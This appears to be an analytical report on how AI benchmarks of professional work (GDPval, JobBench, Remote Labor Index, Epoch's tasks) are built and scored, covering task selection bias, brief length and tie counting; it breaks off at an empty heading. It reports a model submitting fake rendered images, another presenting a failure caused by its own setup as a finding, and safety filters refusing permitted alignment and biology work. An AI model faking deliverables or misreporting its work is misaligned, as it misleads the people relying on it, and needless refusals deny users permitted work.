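GDPval's measured coverage depends heavily on how finely one divides the work. O\*NET lists 41 broad work activities that recur across occupations, such as "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", and Patwardhan and colleagues found 26 of them (63%) in the gold subset. O\*NET's task statements are narrower, and the gold subset includes 208 of 1,470 (14%).

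The abstract of the GDPval paper uses the broad measure when it describes the test as covering the majority of work activities. That measure is easy to satisfy, because one brief for a market report could involve getting information, analysing data and working with computers. The 14% figure counts statements that are closer to what workers would recognise as parts of their job, but it is still generous, since a single brief is enough to count a statement as covered.

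The 1,470 statements are presumably the ones O\*NET lists for GDPval's 44 occupations, about 33 for each. The gold subset covers fewer than five per occupation on average. Most briefs involve several statements, so five briefs per occupation could easily have covered more, and the task authors seem to have repeatedly chosen the same few duties. The full set has six times as many briefs and probably covers more statements.

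Some published scores for whole occupations are based on even less evidence. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives economists a score of 0.88, based on two of the ten mid-level work activities relevant to them. It gives payroll clerks 0.85, based on three test items and one of six activities.

### Where the tests cluster

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 tests of AI agents, which are systems that act in an environment such as a web browser. The tests contain 72,342 tasks. The team sampled about 10,000 and had GPT-5 match each one to O\*NET's job families and work activities. In a check of 90 examples, two human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

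GDPval was the broadest of the 43 tests, although GAIA tied with it on job families. Wang and colleagues put GDPval's coverage at 47.8% of job families (11 of 23) and 58.5% of work activities (24 of 41). The GDPval team's own count of work activities was 26, which is close to 24, so labelling by a model seems to work reasonably well at this coarse level.

The tests as a group concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. By the team's measure, management is 88% digital but makes up only 1.4% of the test examples, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up 0.3%. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites the same research as showing that maths and coding account for 39.7% of benchmarking effort and the related occupations for 3.5% of jobs. The two employment figures may differ because they come from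 different versions of the research or count workers differently. By either figure, the tests over-represent this work by a factor of at least five.

Wang and colleagues attribute this concentration to "methodological convenience", meaning that test builders prefer work that is easy to specify in writing and check automatically. Hong and colleagues also observe that benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade. This explanation is plausible, since a program either passes its tests or fails them, while a manager's decision may take a year to look good or bad. But Wang and colleagues measured only the concentration, not its cause. It could also have arisen because many test builders are programmers themselves, or because AI developers sell a lot of coding tools.

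Better evidence for their explanation is that the tests also neglect "Interacting with Others", a category of activities found in most jobs, including programming. Conversations are hard to specify and to check. GDPval's human graders can judge work that no program could check, which probably helps explain its breadth. But its task writers still had to put everything a stranger would need into the brief, so how easily a task can be specified matters at least as much in GDPval as in the other tests.

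### Coverage in working hours

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, uses a similar method to estimate how many working hours the tests cover. A model tagged the prompts from 29 tests with the O\*NET tasks they involve, and a task counted as covered if it had at least five prompts. The tests cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%. An occupation counted as covered if at least one of its tasks was, which gives 208 of 923 occupations (the match with GDPval's 208 task statements is a coincidence). The covered occupations include 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

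Turning tasks into hours takes another step, because O\*NET asks workers how often they do a task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, fill this gap with a language model. The model judges which of two tasks takes longer each time a worker does it. The team then solves for durations that fit these rankings and add up to a normal working day. If a worker does task $i$ on average $f_i$ times a day and it takes $d_i$ hours each time, its share of working time is

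$$s_i = \frac{f_i\, d_i}{\sum_j f_j\, d_j}.$$

Mercor combines these shares with its own tags to estimate that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The remaining 10% of hours is twice the share of tasks covered, at least partly because the tests favour large occupations. Mercor found that the chance of coverage rises with an occupation's total wages. For example, the tests cover the work of lawyers heavily but barely cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three about equally.

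Mercor calls the results provisional. Its list of 29 tests is incomplete, which lowers measured coverage by an amount it cannot bound. It limited the number of tests per job family, which lowers coverage in heavily tested fields such as software. It also left out saturated tests, on which leading models already score near the top, and so may miss work that AI does well. All three push the 90% figure up. Mercor, which puts its value at $10 billion, also has an interest in a high figure because it runs its own APEX tests, and a mostly untested economy is a large market for such a business.

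I still don't expect a fairer list to overturn the finding. Coverage would have to grow fivefold to reach half of all working hours, and counting a task as tested after five prompts is already lenient. Some of the uncovered hours are also manual work, which tests of digital work can't cover.

### How selection changes the score

A win rate becomes biased when the chance that someone writes a task depends on something that also affects whether the AI does it well. Low coverage alone does not cause this bias. A random 5% of a job's tasks would give an unbiased, though noisy, estimate.

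Suppose we pick an hour of the job at random. Let $w$ be the probability that the AI wins a comparison on that hour's work, and let $p$ be the probability that somebody turns the work into a test task. (This $p$ is different from the $p_k$ in the earlier formula for selection bias, which was a share of the job.) The true win rate is the average of $w$ over the whole job, $E[w]$. The test samples work in proportion to $p$, so it measures $E[pw]/E[p]$ instead. The difference is

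$$\frac{E[pw]}{E[p]} - E[w] \;=\; \frac{E[pw]-E[p]\,E[w]}{E[p]} \;=\; \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,w)}{E[p]}.$$

If people are more likely to write up the work that AI is more likely to win, the covariance is positive and the score is too high. If the two likelihoods are unrelated, the covariance is zero, even if the test covers little of the job.

For example, say 60% of a job is easily specified and the AI wins 70% of comparisons on it. The other 40% depends on context, and there the AI wins 20%. The true win rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. Now suppose authors write up 3% of the easily specified work and 1% of the rest. Then

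$$E[p] = 0.6 \times 0.03 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.022,$$
$$E[pw] = 0.6 \times 0.03 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.0134,$$

and the measured win rate is 0.0134 / 0.022, or about 0.61. The covariance is 0.0134 − 0.022 × 0.50 = 0.0024, and dividing it by 0.022 gives the same 11-point bias.

Only the three-to-one ratio affects the bias here. If authors wrote ten times as many tasks of both kinds, the estimate would be less noisy but just as biased. A higher ratio increases the bias, so at ten to one the measured rate is 0.67. It can never exceed 0.70, the AI's win rate on the easy part.

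The three-to-one ratio is made up, and nobody seems to have measured the real ratio for any profession. The closest thing to an experiment is Mercor's published comparison of the public GDPval tasks with its own extended version of the test, whose tasks it keeps private.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
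| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Both versions are meant to cover the same 44 occupations, yet every model scores at least 13 points lower on Mercor's. Fable 5 goes from last of the five to first. The models may have been partly trained on the public tasks or similar ones, which would explain part of the drop regardless of who wrote the briefs. Mercor may also have chosen harder work. I think training plays some part, because the drop varies a lot between models and harder tasks alone would probably have lowered the scores more evenly. A new set of tasks that neither OpenAI nor a company selling tests had picked would help separate the two explanations.

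### Selection for difficulty

The sign of the bias reverses when test builders keep tasks because models fail them. Take the same job, and suppose authors draft both kinds of work in their true proportions. They then run a model once on each draft and throw away every task it wins. Drafts of the easy kind survive 30% of the time, and drafts of the contextual kind 80%. The measured win rate on what remains is

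$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.19}{0.50} = 0.38,$$

which is 12 points too low. If the authors also favoured easily specified work by three to one, the measured rate would be 0.51. That is almost exactly right, but only because two large errors happen to cancel, and a slightly better model or a stricter filter would upset the balance.

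GDPx, on which the best model scored 12%, appears to select strongly for difficulty. Kan and colleagues discuss how to write tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, and stress that a task must be hard for the right reasons, which requires expertise in the field. Nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. The models can still be useful in both fields, and we can learn almost nothing from these scores about how much of either field they can handle.

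The 12% also reflects some refusals, which count as failures. Kan and colleagues report that safety filters lowered the overall scores of some leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by blocking work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research.

GDPx can still serve its purpose, which is to track the strongest models. A test that every model passes cannot rank them. Rankings also seem to change less than absolute scores do when the sample of work changes. Wan and colleagues compared ten models on 143 kinds of work activity and found broadly similar rankings on most of them. A skewed test can therefore help a purchaser choose between two models if the gap between them is wide. Someone estimating how much of a job AI can do needs the absolute score, which the skew biases.

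By excluding saturated tests, Mercor selects for difficulty among whole tests rather than single tasks. Work that AI already does well can therefore end up in the same category on the benchmark map as work that nobody has tested. Barton's accounting tasks show that a test can become saturated quickly. The leading models now complete them almost perfectly, but eighteen months before the study, the best models did worse on them than the average accountant. Under the map's rule, a public test made of such tasks would have counted towards coverage then but not now. Measured coverage can thus fall as models improve, even if nobody withdraws a test.

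### Choosing work that people want to delegate

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) based *JobBench* on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the O\*NET duties of their own occupation from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to take them on. They chose 35 occupations with average ratings above 3 and high total wages, and built 130 tasks around the duties that workers most wanted to delegate. Reporters, for instance, wanted help checking facts against source material. Li and colleagues contrast a GDPval task, in which a reporter edits a story from a ready-made packet, with their own, in which the reporter must cross-check several years of water-quality data against official guidance.

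The best system on JobBench, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, scored 45.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9%, compared with 83.0% on GDPval. That 44-point gap can't be attributed to the choice of work alone, because the scoring differs too. JobBench groups its checklist items into chains and gives credit for a chain only if the system passes every item, with no comparison to a human's deliverable. A model that passes each of five linked items 90% of the time, independently, would earn credit for only 59% of such chains.

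A comparison within JobBench is more informative. The scores above come from its main set of 65 tasks. Another 65 tasks cover the same occupations but are easier, with fewer conflicts between files and no need to search the web. Scores on the easier set were 26 to 31 points higher, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were only about eight points apart on the main set. Since the same team wrote and scored both sets, this is decent evidence that the choice of tasks within an occupation can change a score by as much as several generations of models do.

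JobBench also favors tasks that agents can solve. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the agents, between them, passed more than 90% of its scoring chains. This was meant to remove faulty tasks, since a check that no agent passes may be wrong. But it also removes sound tasks that no current system can do, which is the opposite of how GDPx's tasks seem to have been chosen. JobBench's score may therefore overstate how well AI does the work that people want to delegate, even though it is far below GDPval's.

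Choosing tasks that workers want to delegate makes sense for an employer who wants to know which tools would please the staff. For estimating how much of a job AI could do, it is another kind of selection, and its effect depends on whether workers tend to want to hand off the tasks AI does well. Some tedious tasks are easy for AI, but others, like reconciling conflicting records, are tedious partly because they are hard to do reliably.

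### What reweighting can correct

Test builders can correct for this bias by giving more weight to the kinds of tasks they have too few of, as pollsters do when they interview too few young people. In the example with the 0.61 score, someone who knew that 40% of the job depends on context could calculate separate win rates for the tasks that depend on context and those that don't, then weight them 40% and 60% to recover the true 0.50. Each task gets a weight of $1/p$, where $p$ is its chance of being written, so a task that is a third as likely to be written counts three times as much.

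The choice of weights can matter a lot. One widely used method rates 44% of massage therapists' tasks as exposed to AI, including keeping treatment records and writing treatment plans, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks take only 16% of the therapists' working time. When they weighted tasks by time in all occupations, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations changed. Their figures measure exposure rather than win rates, but the same correction would make sense for GDPval, which weights occupations equally and also weights the tasks within each occupation equally. The corrected figures would still be approximate because the durations come from a language model's rankings, although the team checked those durations against data from workers in several occupations.

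Reweighting also needs enough tasks of each kind. The gold subset has five tasks per occupation, so splitting them further would leave one or two in each group, and a single unusual task could then count for a large part of the job. Even with more tasks, reweighting corrects only for differences that the categories capture. Clean and messy month-end closes carry the same O\*NET label, so if accountants write up the clean ones and skip the messy ones, giving month-end closes more weight would only count the clean ones more heavily.

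If no one writes tasks for some kind of work, its $p$ is zero and there is nothing to multiply. The only remedy is to write the missing tasks. Wan and colleagues try to do this cheaply. A model plays a worker, an interviewer asks it about saving time, and its answers are turned into prompts. This gives them tests for all 2,087 of O\*NET's detailed work activities, a level between the 41 broad activities and the task statements. They estimate that their prompts cost less than $1,000 to produce and GDPval's more than $500,000, but they acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are higher quality.

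This method fills in the O\*NET list but not the duties that O\*NET itself omits, and I doubt it removes much of the bias. It first looks for prompts that would save the most time, so it starts with work that suits a chatbot. A second model then checks that each prompt contains everything needed to answer it. GDPval's reviewers applied much the same rule, and the messy month-end close would fail it again. To avoid this rule, a test has to give the AI real work with its original context, as some tests built from real commissions do.

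### How far the untested work could move the total

Without any assumption about the untested work, the most we can do is bound the answer. Let $c$ be the share of the work that a test covers and $w$ the AI's win rate on that part, assuming the test measures it correctly. On the rest, the AI might lose every comparison or win every one. The overall win rate therefore lies between

$$cw \quad\text{and}\quad cw + (1-c).$$

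With 10% coverage and a win rate of 80%, the range runs from 0.08 to 0.98. Its width is always $1-c$, here 0.90, so a higher score on the covered work shifts the range a little but doesn't narrow it. GDPval's gold subset covers 14% of O\*NET tasks, and GPT-5.5's reported score is 84.9%, which gives a range of 0.12 to 0.98. This calculation assumes that all O\*NET tasks are equally large, and it applies only to the 44 occupations in GDPval.

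Both extremes are implausible, because an AI that drafts good contracts will win some comparisons on neighbouring legal work and lose some on physical work. Narrowing the range requires an assumption, which should be stated openly. Assuming that AI does no better on the untested work than on the tested work lowers the top of the first range from 0.98 to 0.80. Assuming that it wins at least a fifth of comparisons on the untested work raises the bottom from 0.08 to 0.26. Both assumptions seem reasonable to me for desk work, but together they still leave a range 54 points wide.

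The bounds also show that, if AI wins 84.9% of comparisons on the tested work, the test would have to cover about 59% of all the work to guarantee, without such assumptions, that AI wins at least half of all comparisons.

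## What happens when the instructions are thin or the job is real

If complete briefs make tasks easier for AI, removing some detail should lower its score. Patwardhan and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, and its score fell. Other researchers have tested AI on work that existed before the test did, such as paid freelance projects and a research organisation's own routine jobs. AI has mostly scored much lower on this work than on GDPval, but the tests differ in so many ways that it's hard to attribute the gap to task authors.

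### Cutting the briefs to 42% of their length

Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote GDPval's briefs with less context, leaving out such things as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and formatting details. They averaged 42% of the originals' length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process). GPT-5 then worked from the short briefs, and expert graders judged the results.

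GPT-5 did worse, and the team singles out its difficulty in working out the context. They do not state in the text how much worse it did. An exact number would be hard to compare with the headline results anyway, because they used an earlier version of the gold subset, on which GPT-5's win rates were different. They tested only this one 2025 model, so the experiment is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

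The short briefs also removed guidance on data, approach and formatting. Finding the right data and choosing an approach are part of the job, but guessing how a stranger would like a document formatted is a smaller skill that a new employee can usually pick up from a few old documents. Formatting could account for a good part of the fall, because it was already GPT-5's main weakness on the full briefs. When the team added general instructions to check layouts and avoid odd characters, the model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

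However, the experiment was a fairly mild test. It removed the directions to the data but apparently left the data in the attached files, so a model that searched them carefully could still find what it needed. An accountant's knowledge that a van lease is recorded under repairs, by contrast, may not be in any file. The experiment also didn't test whether a model would raise something nobody had asked about. In an example from Surge AI's tax test, an agent correctly told a client that either of two sale dates would preserve her tax break, but didn't mention the deadline after which she would lose it.

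*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score is weaker evidence that the AI can find relevant sources if the test supplies them, and weaker evidence that it can decide what the situation calls for if the test fixes the form of the output. GDPval's full briefs often do both. The fall in GPT-5's score confirms that this help benefited at least that model.

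### Would people do worse too?

A professional given the short brief would probably do worse too, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not report testing this. They still compared GPT-5 with the task authors, who didn't need a brief.

As an invented example, suppose there are no ties and the AI wins 40% of comparisons when it has the full brief. With the short brief, it wins 28% against the same human deliverables. If other professionals also worked from the short brief, the AI might win 36% against them. Of the 12-point fall, 4 points would then come from the AI handling thin instructions less well than people do, and 8 from comparing it with professionals who had the full brief.

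The right comparison depends on whom the AI would replace. An accountant who has had the same client for eight years knows more than a short brief contains, so an employer thinking of replacing her should compare an AI given only that brief with someone who has the full background. A firm choosing between AI and a temporary contractor should give both the short brief.

Running the missing comparison would not have cost much. The team estimates that the average task in the gold subset takes $361 worth of a professional's time, so having new people do 50 of the tasks from the short briefs would have cost about $18,000, plus grading.

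### Most graders found the original briefs realistic

GDPval's graders also rated how well each original brief specified the work. They rated 89.1% of the gold subset's briefs well specified, 8.3% underspecified and 2.7% overspecified. The figures for the full set are nearly identical. Patwardhan and colleagues use "well specified" to mean that the instructions closely matched the clarity and detail people expect in real work.

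This counts against the idea that the briefs are unusually complete. If task authors had included far more detail than a client or manager would, graders should have noticed it in more than one brief in forty. Graders complained about too little detail three times as often as they complained about too much.

Yet the GDPval paper lists precise specification among the benchmark's limitations, and notes that in real life it often takes effort to work out what a task involves. The most likely explanation is that the graders read the briefs as outsiders. A manager might ask an employee to "update the Henderson figures before Friday", which is clear to somebody who has been in the meetings. Anyone else, including a grader from another firm, would need two paragraphs of explanation and the right spreadsheet. The grader therefore wouldn't call those paragraphs excessive, even though the original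 employee never received them in writing.

The ratings are therefore decent evidence that GDPval's briefs are clear enough to work from, but poor evidence about how much of that clarity normally comes with the request rather than from the worker. It would have helped if graders had also rated the short briefs. If graders had found the short briefs unrealistically vague, the experiment would overstate the advantage that GDPval's briefs give to AI. If they had found them as realistic as the long ones, the fall in GPT-5's win rate would belong in any estimate of the bias.

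### Buying old projects from freelancers

Another way to avoid invented tasks is to use jobs that somebody has already paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, did this for *Remote Labor Index*. They advertised on the freelance marketplace Upwork and bought samples of past projects from the people they hired.

The index contains 240 projects. One project was to make five short 3D animations that show off a pair of earbuds, and another was to produce a bathroom design and furniture layouts for a flat. The median project took a human 11.5 hours, compared with 5 hours for GDPval's gold subset. The largest project in the index took 450 hours and cost $22,500.

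The freelancers still decided which old projects to sell. They received an average of $41 per sample and had to confirm that they had the right to sell it. At that price, they probably favored well-documented jobs here too. Of the 550 projects the team collected from freelancers, it kept 207 for the index. The team found nearly all the other projects in the index online and used them with the creators' permission, and it commissioned a few itself.

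The instructions are also detailed. Mazeika and colleagues required the brief and files to contain everything needed to finish the project, much as GDPval's reviewers did. They asked freelancers for missing material and reorganised each brief under standard headings, keeping the client's wording where they could. The brief for a browser game, for instance, limits file size to 5 MB and specifies a slight bounce when objects land.

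The agents also had instructions not to ask questions. A human freelancer who doesn't understand something can ask the client, and knowing when to ask is a useful skill. Neither the Remote Labor Index nor GDPval tests it.

### What the freelance index leaves out

Before collecting anything, Mazeika and colleagues cut Upwork's 64 categories of work to 43 or 45 (they report both figures). They excluded work that needs a physical presence, a team or contact with the client, such as photography, project management and coaching. They also excluded search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear, and most legal work because it involves personal data. The finished index covers 23 categories.

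Leaving out teamwork and contact with clients probably raises AI's score. But the team also excluded content writing and related categories, reasoning that AI could already do many such projects and including them would reveal little. That exclusion lowers the estimate of how much of the work AI can do, as with GDPx.

The effect could have been large at first. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the excluded writing made up 10% of the market and that AI could do 80% of it. Adding it back would turn a score of 2.5% into

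$$0.9 \times 2.5\% + 0.1 \times 80\% \approx 10\%,$$

or four times as much. The same correction to a score of 41.3% gives about 45%, so it matters much less now.

The mix of the remaining projects may also lower the score. Mazeika and colleagues placed one advertisement per category, however many jobs each category contains. They note that software makes up a larger share of actual Upwork jobs than of the category list, and AI does comparatively well at software. Their claim to represent the market better than earlier tests is still reasonable. The average completion time, for example, is close to that of 275 Upwork jobs they sampled separately. But the index represents a filtered version of the market, and the filters bias the score in different directions.

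### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The index's main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which graders find the AI's deliverable at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client. Three people assess each deliverable and the majority decides. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%.

Judging by the written explanations, these failures rarely seem to come from missing context, so a fuller brief would not have helped much. Graders found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, incomplete work in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%, and some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Others drew with crude geometric shapes, or produced several views of a house that didn't match one another.

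The team checked every success by hand but only 50 of the failures. It found no mistakes among those 50, which puts the rate of wrongly failed deliverables below 5.8% with 95% confidence. The best score was 2.5%, so there could still have been more wrongly failed projects than successful ones. I doubt there were many, because most of the faults were obvious, but the earliest scores are less precise than they seem.

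Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Thirty-five successes out of 218 is 16.1%, and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%, so the Center for AI Safety probably tested the remaining projects later and revised the figure.

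The increase came partly from better models and partly from changes in how the agents were run. According to 新智元, the agents worked with a second agent that played a demanding client, opened their files and sent the work back for correction. They had up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. In the 2025 tests, the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months without any change in who chose the projects. So even if the choice of projects made this test harder than the market it samples, it did not keep the best score low for long.

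### One model, two very different scores

GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the freelance projects, whereas OpenAI reported that it won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval. Both figures count work that is as good as the human's, so the treatment of ties doesn't explain the gap.

The kind of work explains more of it. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, while their own projects include a lot of video, 3D modelling, audio and architecture. A model that writes a good memo may be unable to animate an earbud. The models also rank differently on the two sets of work. In Mercor's comparison, Fable 5 scored about six points below Opus 4.8 on the public GDPval tasks, but its automation rate on the freelance projects was nearly twice that of Opus 4.8. If the freelance projects were just a harder version of GDPval, the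 models would probably rank in roughly the same order on both.

Length is a less convincing explanation than it first appears, even though GDPval's win rates fell as tasks got longer and the freelance projects are longer on average. 新智元 reports that the usual link between how long a job takes people and how hard it is for AI does not hold on the freelance index. A person may need many hours to build an interactive chart that a model can code in minutes, but the model can fail completely at a short animation.

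The judging differs as well. GDPval's graders saw unlabelled deliverables and spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison. The freelance index's graders knew which deliverable came from the AI, had training in common AI mistakes, and took about 11 minutes. They could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. 新智元 reports that an automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake rendered images, which a judge could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry.

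### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, took tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

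This setup is closer than GDPval or the freelance index to how employees receive work. The model has to look through the organisation's material and decide what matters, instead of receiving a packet that a reviewer has already checked for completeness. It still can't ask colleagues questions, which a new employee would do constantly.

Hong and colleagues scored the results against a checklist of the standards they would apply to an employee. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, and they would have rejected or sent back every one of these deliverables if a person had submitted it.

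Some of the failures came from poor judgement. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models, although its own setup had caused the problem. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis, which have clearer goals.

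Missing context doesn't explain the problems with the chart well, since examples were available to study. It doesn't explain the problems with the experiment either, because an experienced researcher from any organisation should have been suspicious when a fifth of the runs came back empty. Both failures look more like weaknesses in general skill, some of it tacit, than gaps in local context. Longer instructions might still have hidden those weaknesses. A brief that gave the output limit and the number of chart items would have made both tasks much easier, and an author preparing the tasks for strangers could easily have added those details.

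Epoch's researchers considered AI's abilities when choosing tasks. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a forerunner to the reports, a researcher looked for three tasks that would expose the main obstacles to automating his work, and AI failed all three. For the new reports, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Hong and colleagues had kept the task as a twelfth, with equal weight and a score of 100%, the leaders' average would have been about 68%. The difference is small, but it will grow if they keep removing tasks that AI has mastered.

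Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with six newer models. None met the employee standard, although the two in the title led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Eleven tasks from one organisation can't represent office work in general, and an organisation that studies AI is an unusual employer. Still, the results show that a model can rank near the top and not be ready to take over a modest set of real duties.

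### Why authorship can't explain the gaps

The three tests differ in almost everything that could affect a score.

| | GDPval gold subset | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's automation reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the work | Professionals recruited to write tasks | Freelancers selling old projects, then the researchers | Epoch's own researchers |
| Number of tasks | 220 | 240 | 11 |
| What the AI receives | A self-contained brief | A self-contained brief | Roughly a new employee's context |
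| What the score counts | Comparisons the AI wins or ties | Projects as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client | Checklist items met |
| Example from 2026 | GPT-5.5, 84.9% | GPT-5.5, 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra, 65% |

The scoring rule alone can completely change a result. The leading models on Epoch's tasks scored 65% because the researchers counted checklist items, but the same work would have scored zero if they had counted only finished tasks they would accept from an employee. We therefore can't tell which set of work is harder by comparing GPT-6 Astra's 65% with its score of about 21% on the freelance index.

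GDPval and the freelance index also have similar rules about context, which complicates comparing them. If self-contained briefs were the main reason for GDPval's high scores, the freelance index should have benefited too, but GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% on it. This suggests that other differences, especially the kind of work, mattered more. GDPval's choice of task authors could still have introduced considerable bias within an occupation, as the easier and harder halves of JobBench suggest, but comparisons between whole tests are too crude to measure it.

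### An experiment that would isolate it

A single employer could isolate the effect of authorship. It would ask staff in one occupation to log their work for a month, then draw jobs from the log at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to the hours it took. The same staff would also write test tasks under GDPval's rules. For this first comparison, all the briefs would go through the same clean-up. One model would attempt both sets, and the same graders would compare its deliverables with the staff's without knowing which were which. If the model won more often on the tasks staff wrote than on the logged jobs, the difference would estimate the bias from letting staff choose the tasks.

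Matching the two sets for length or difficulty beforehand would be a mistake. If task authors tend to pick short, tidy jobs, that tendency is part of how their choice changes the score. Researchers could adjust for length afterwards to find out why the sets differ.

The model would also attempt the logged jobs from the original requests, with access to the files the employee had at the time. A fall in its win rate would show how much cleaning up the briefs had helped. Colleagues new to the job could work from the same requests, which would supply the human comparison missing from OpenAI's experiment.

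The main obstacle is size. Suppose the true win rates are 50% on the logged jobs and 61% on the chosen ones, and graders give one verdict per task with no ties. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each set would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.61 \times 0.39\bigr)}{(0.61-0.50)^2} \approx 316$$

tasks. That makes 632 for a single occupation, nearly three times the whole gold subset, and more than 600 hours of grading if each comparison takes as long as GDPval's did. Several attempts and graders per task would reduce the number somewhat. Privacy would be easier to handle than in a public test, because the files would never have to leave the company. The employer would still need another method for work that leaves no file.

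## How graders choose between two pieces of work

A representative set of tasks would still give a misleading win rate if graders judged the work badly. The task author also influences the graders' verdicts through the brief and the reference deliverable.

### From two files to a percentage

OpenAI recruited additional professionals from each occupation to rank the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues found that a grader's first comparison on each task took longer, averaging 109 minutes, presumably because the grader had to learn the files.

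For the concierge task, a model produces three PDFs, and three graders compare each one with the author's PDF. Suppose the nine verdicts are four wins for the AI, two ties and three losses. The model's win rate on that task is 44% if only wins count and 67% if ties count too. The headline rate is the average over all 220 tasks. At an hour per comparison, the 1,980 comparisons for one model take nearly a year of full-time work, which helps explain why OpenAI also wanted an automated grader.

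The nine verdicts on a task are not independent, because they all involve the same human deliverable. If the author handed in weak work, any model can easily win all nine comparisons. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be 1.1 points if the verdicts were independent. It would be 3.4 points, the same as for 220 single verdicts, if all nine verdicts on a task always matched. The true value is somewhere in between.

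### What a tie is worth

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives the same results in three forms, which makes it possible to see how much the treatment of ties matters.

| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | "No ties" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking was above parity however one counts, since it won 49.8% of comparisons and lost 29.1%. But the 70.9% figure includes ties, so it is 21 points higher than the share of comparisons in which the AI did better.

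Ties affect the trend even more. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, the headline figure rose by 32.1 points, while clear wins rose by only 14.3. More than half of the rise came from ties, whose share grew from 3.3% to 21.1%. OpenAI did not explain this jump in its announcement. Some increase is natural, because two good reports are harder to separate than a good one and a bad one. Graders may also have become more willing to call a tie, or OpenAI may have changed its instructions to them.

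It doesn't explain the "no ties" column either. Dropping the tied comparisons would give GPT-5.2 Thinking 49.8 / (49.8 + 29.1) = 63.1%, which is not the published figure. Counting each tie as half a win gives 60.4%, which is closer, so perhaps graders had to pick a side in those comparisons and split nearly evenly. Counting ties this way is also the most sensible way to get a single number, because the result is exactly 50% at parity, however many ties there are.

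### The author's influence on the verdict

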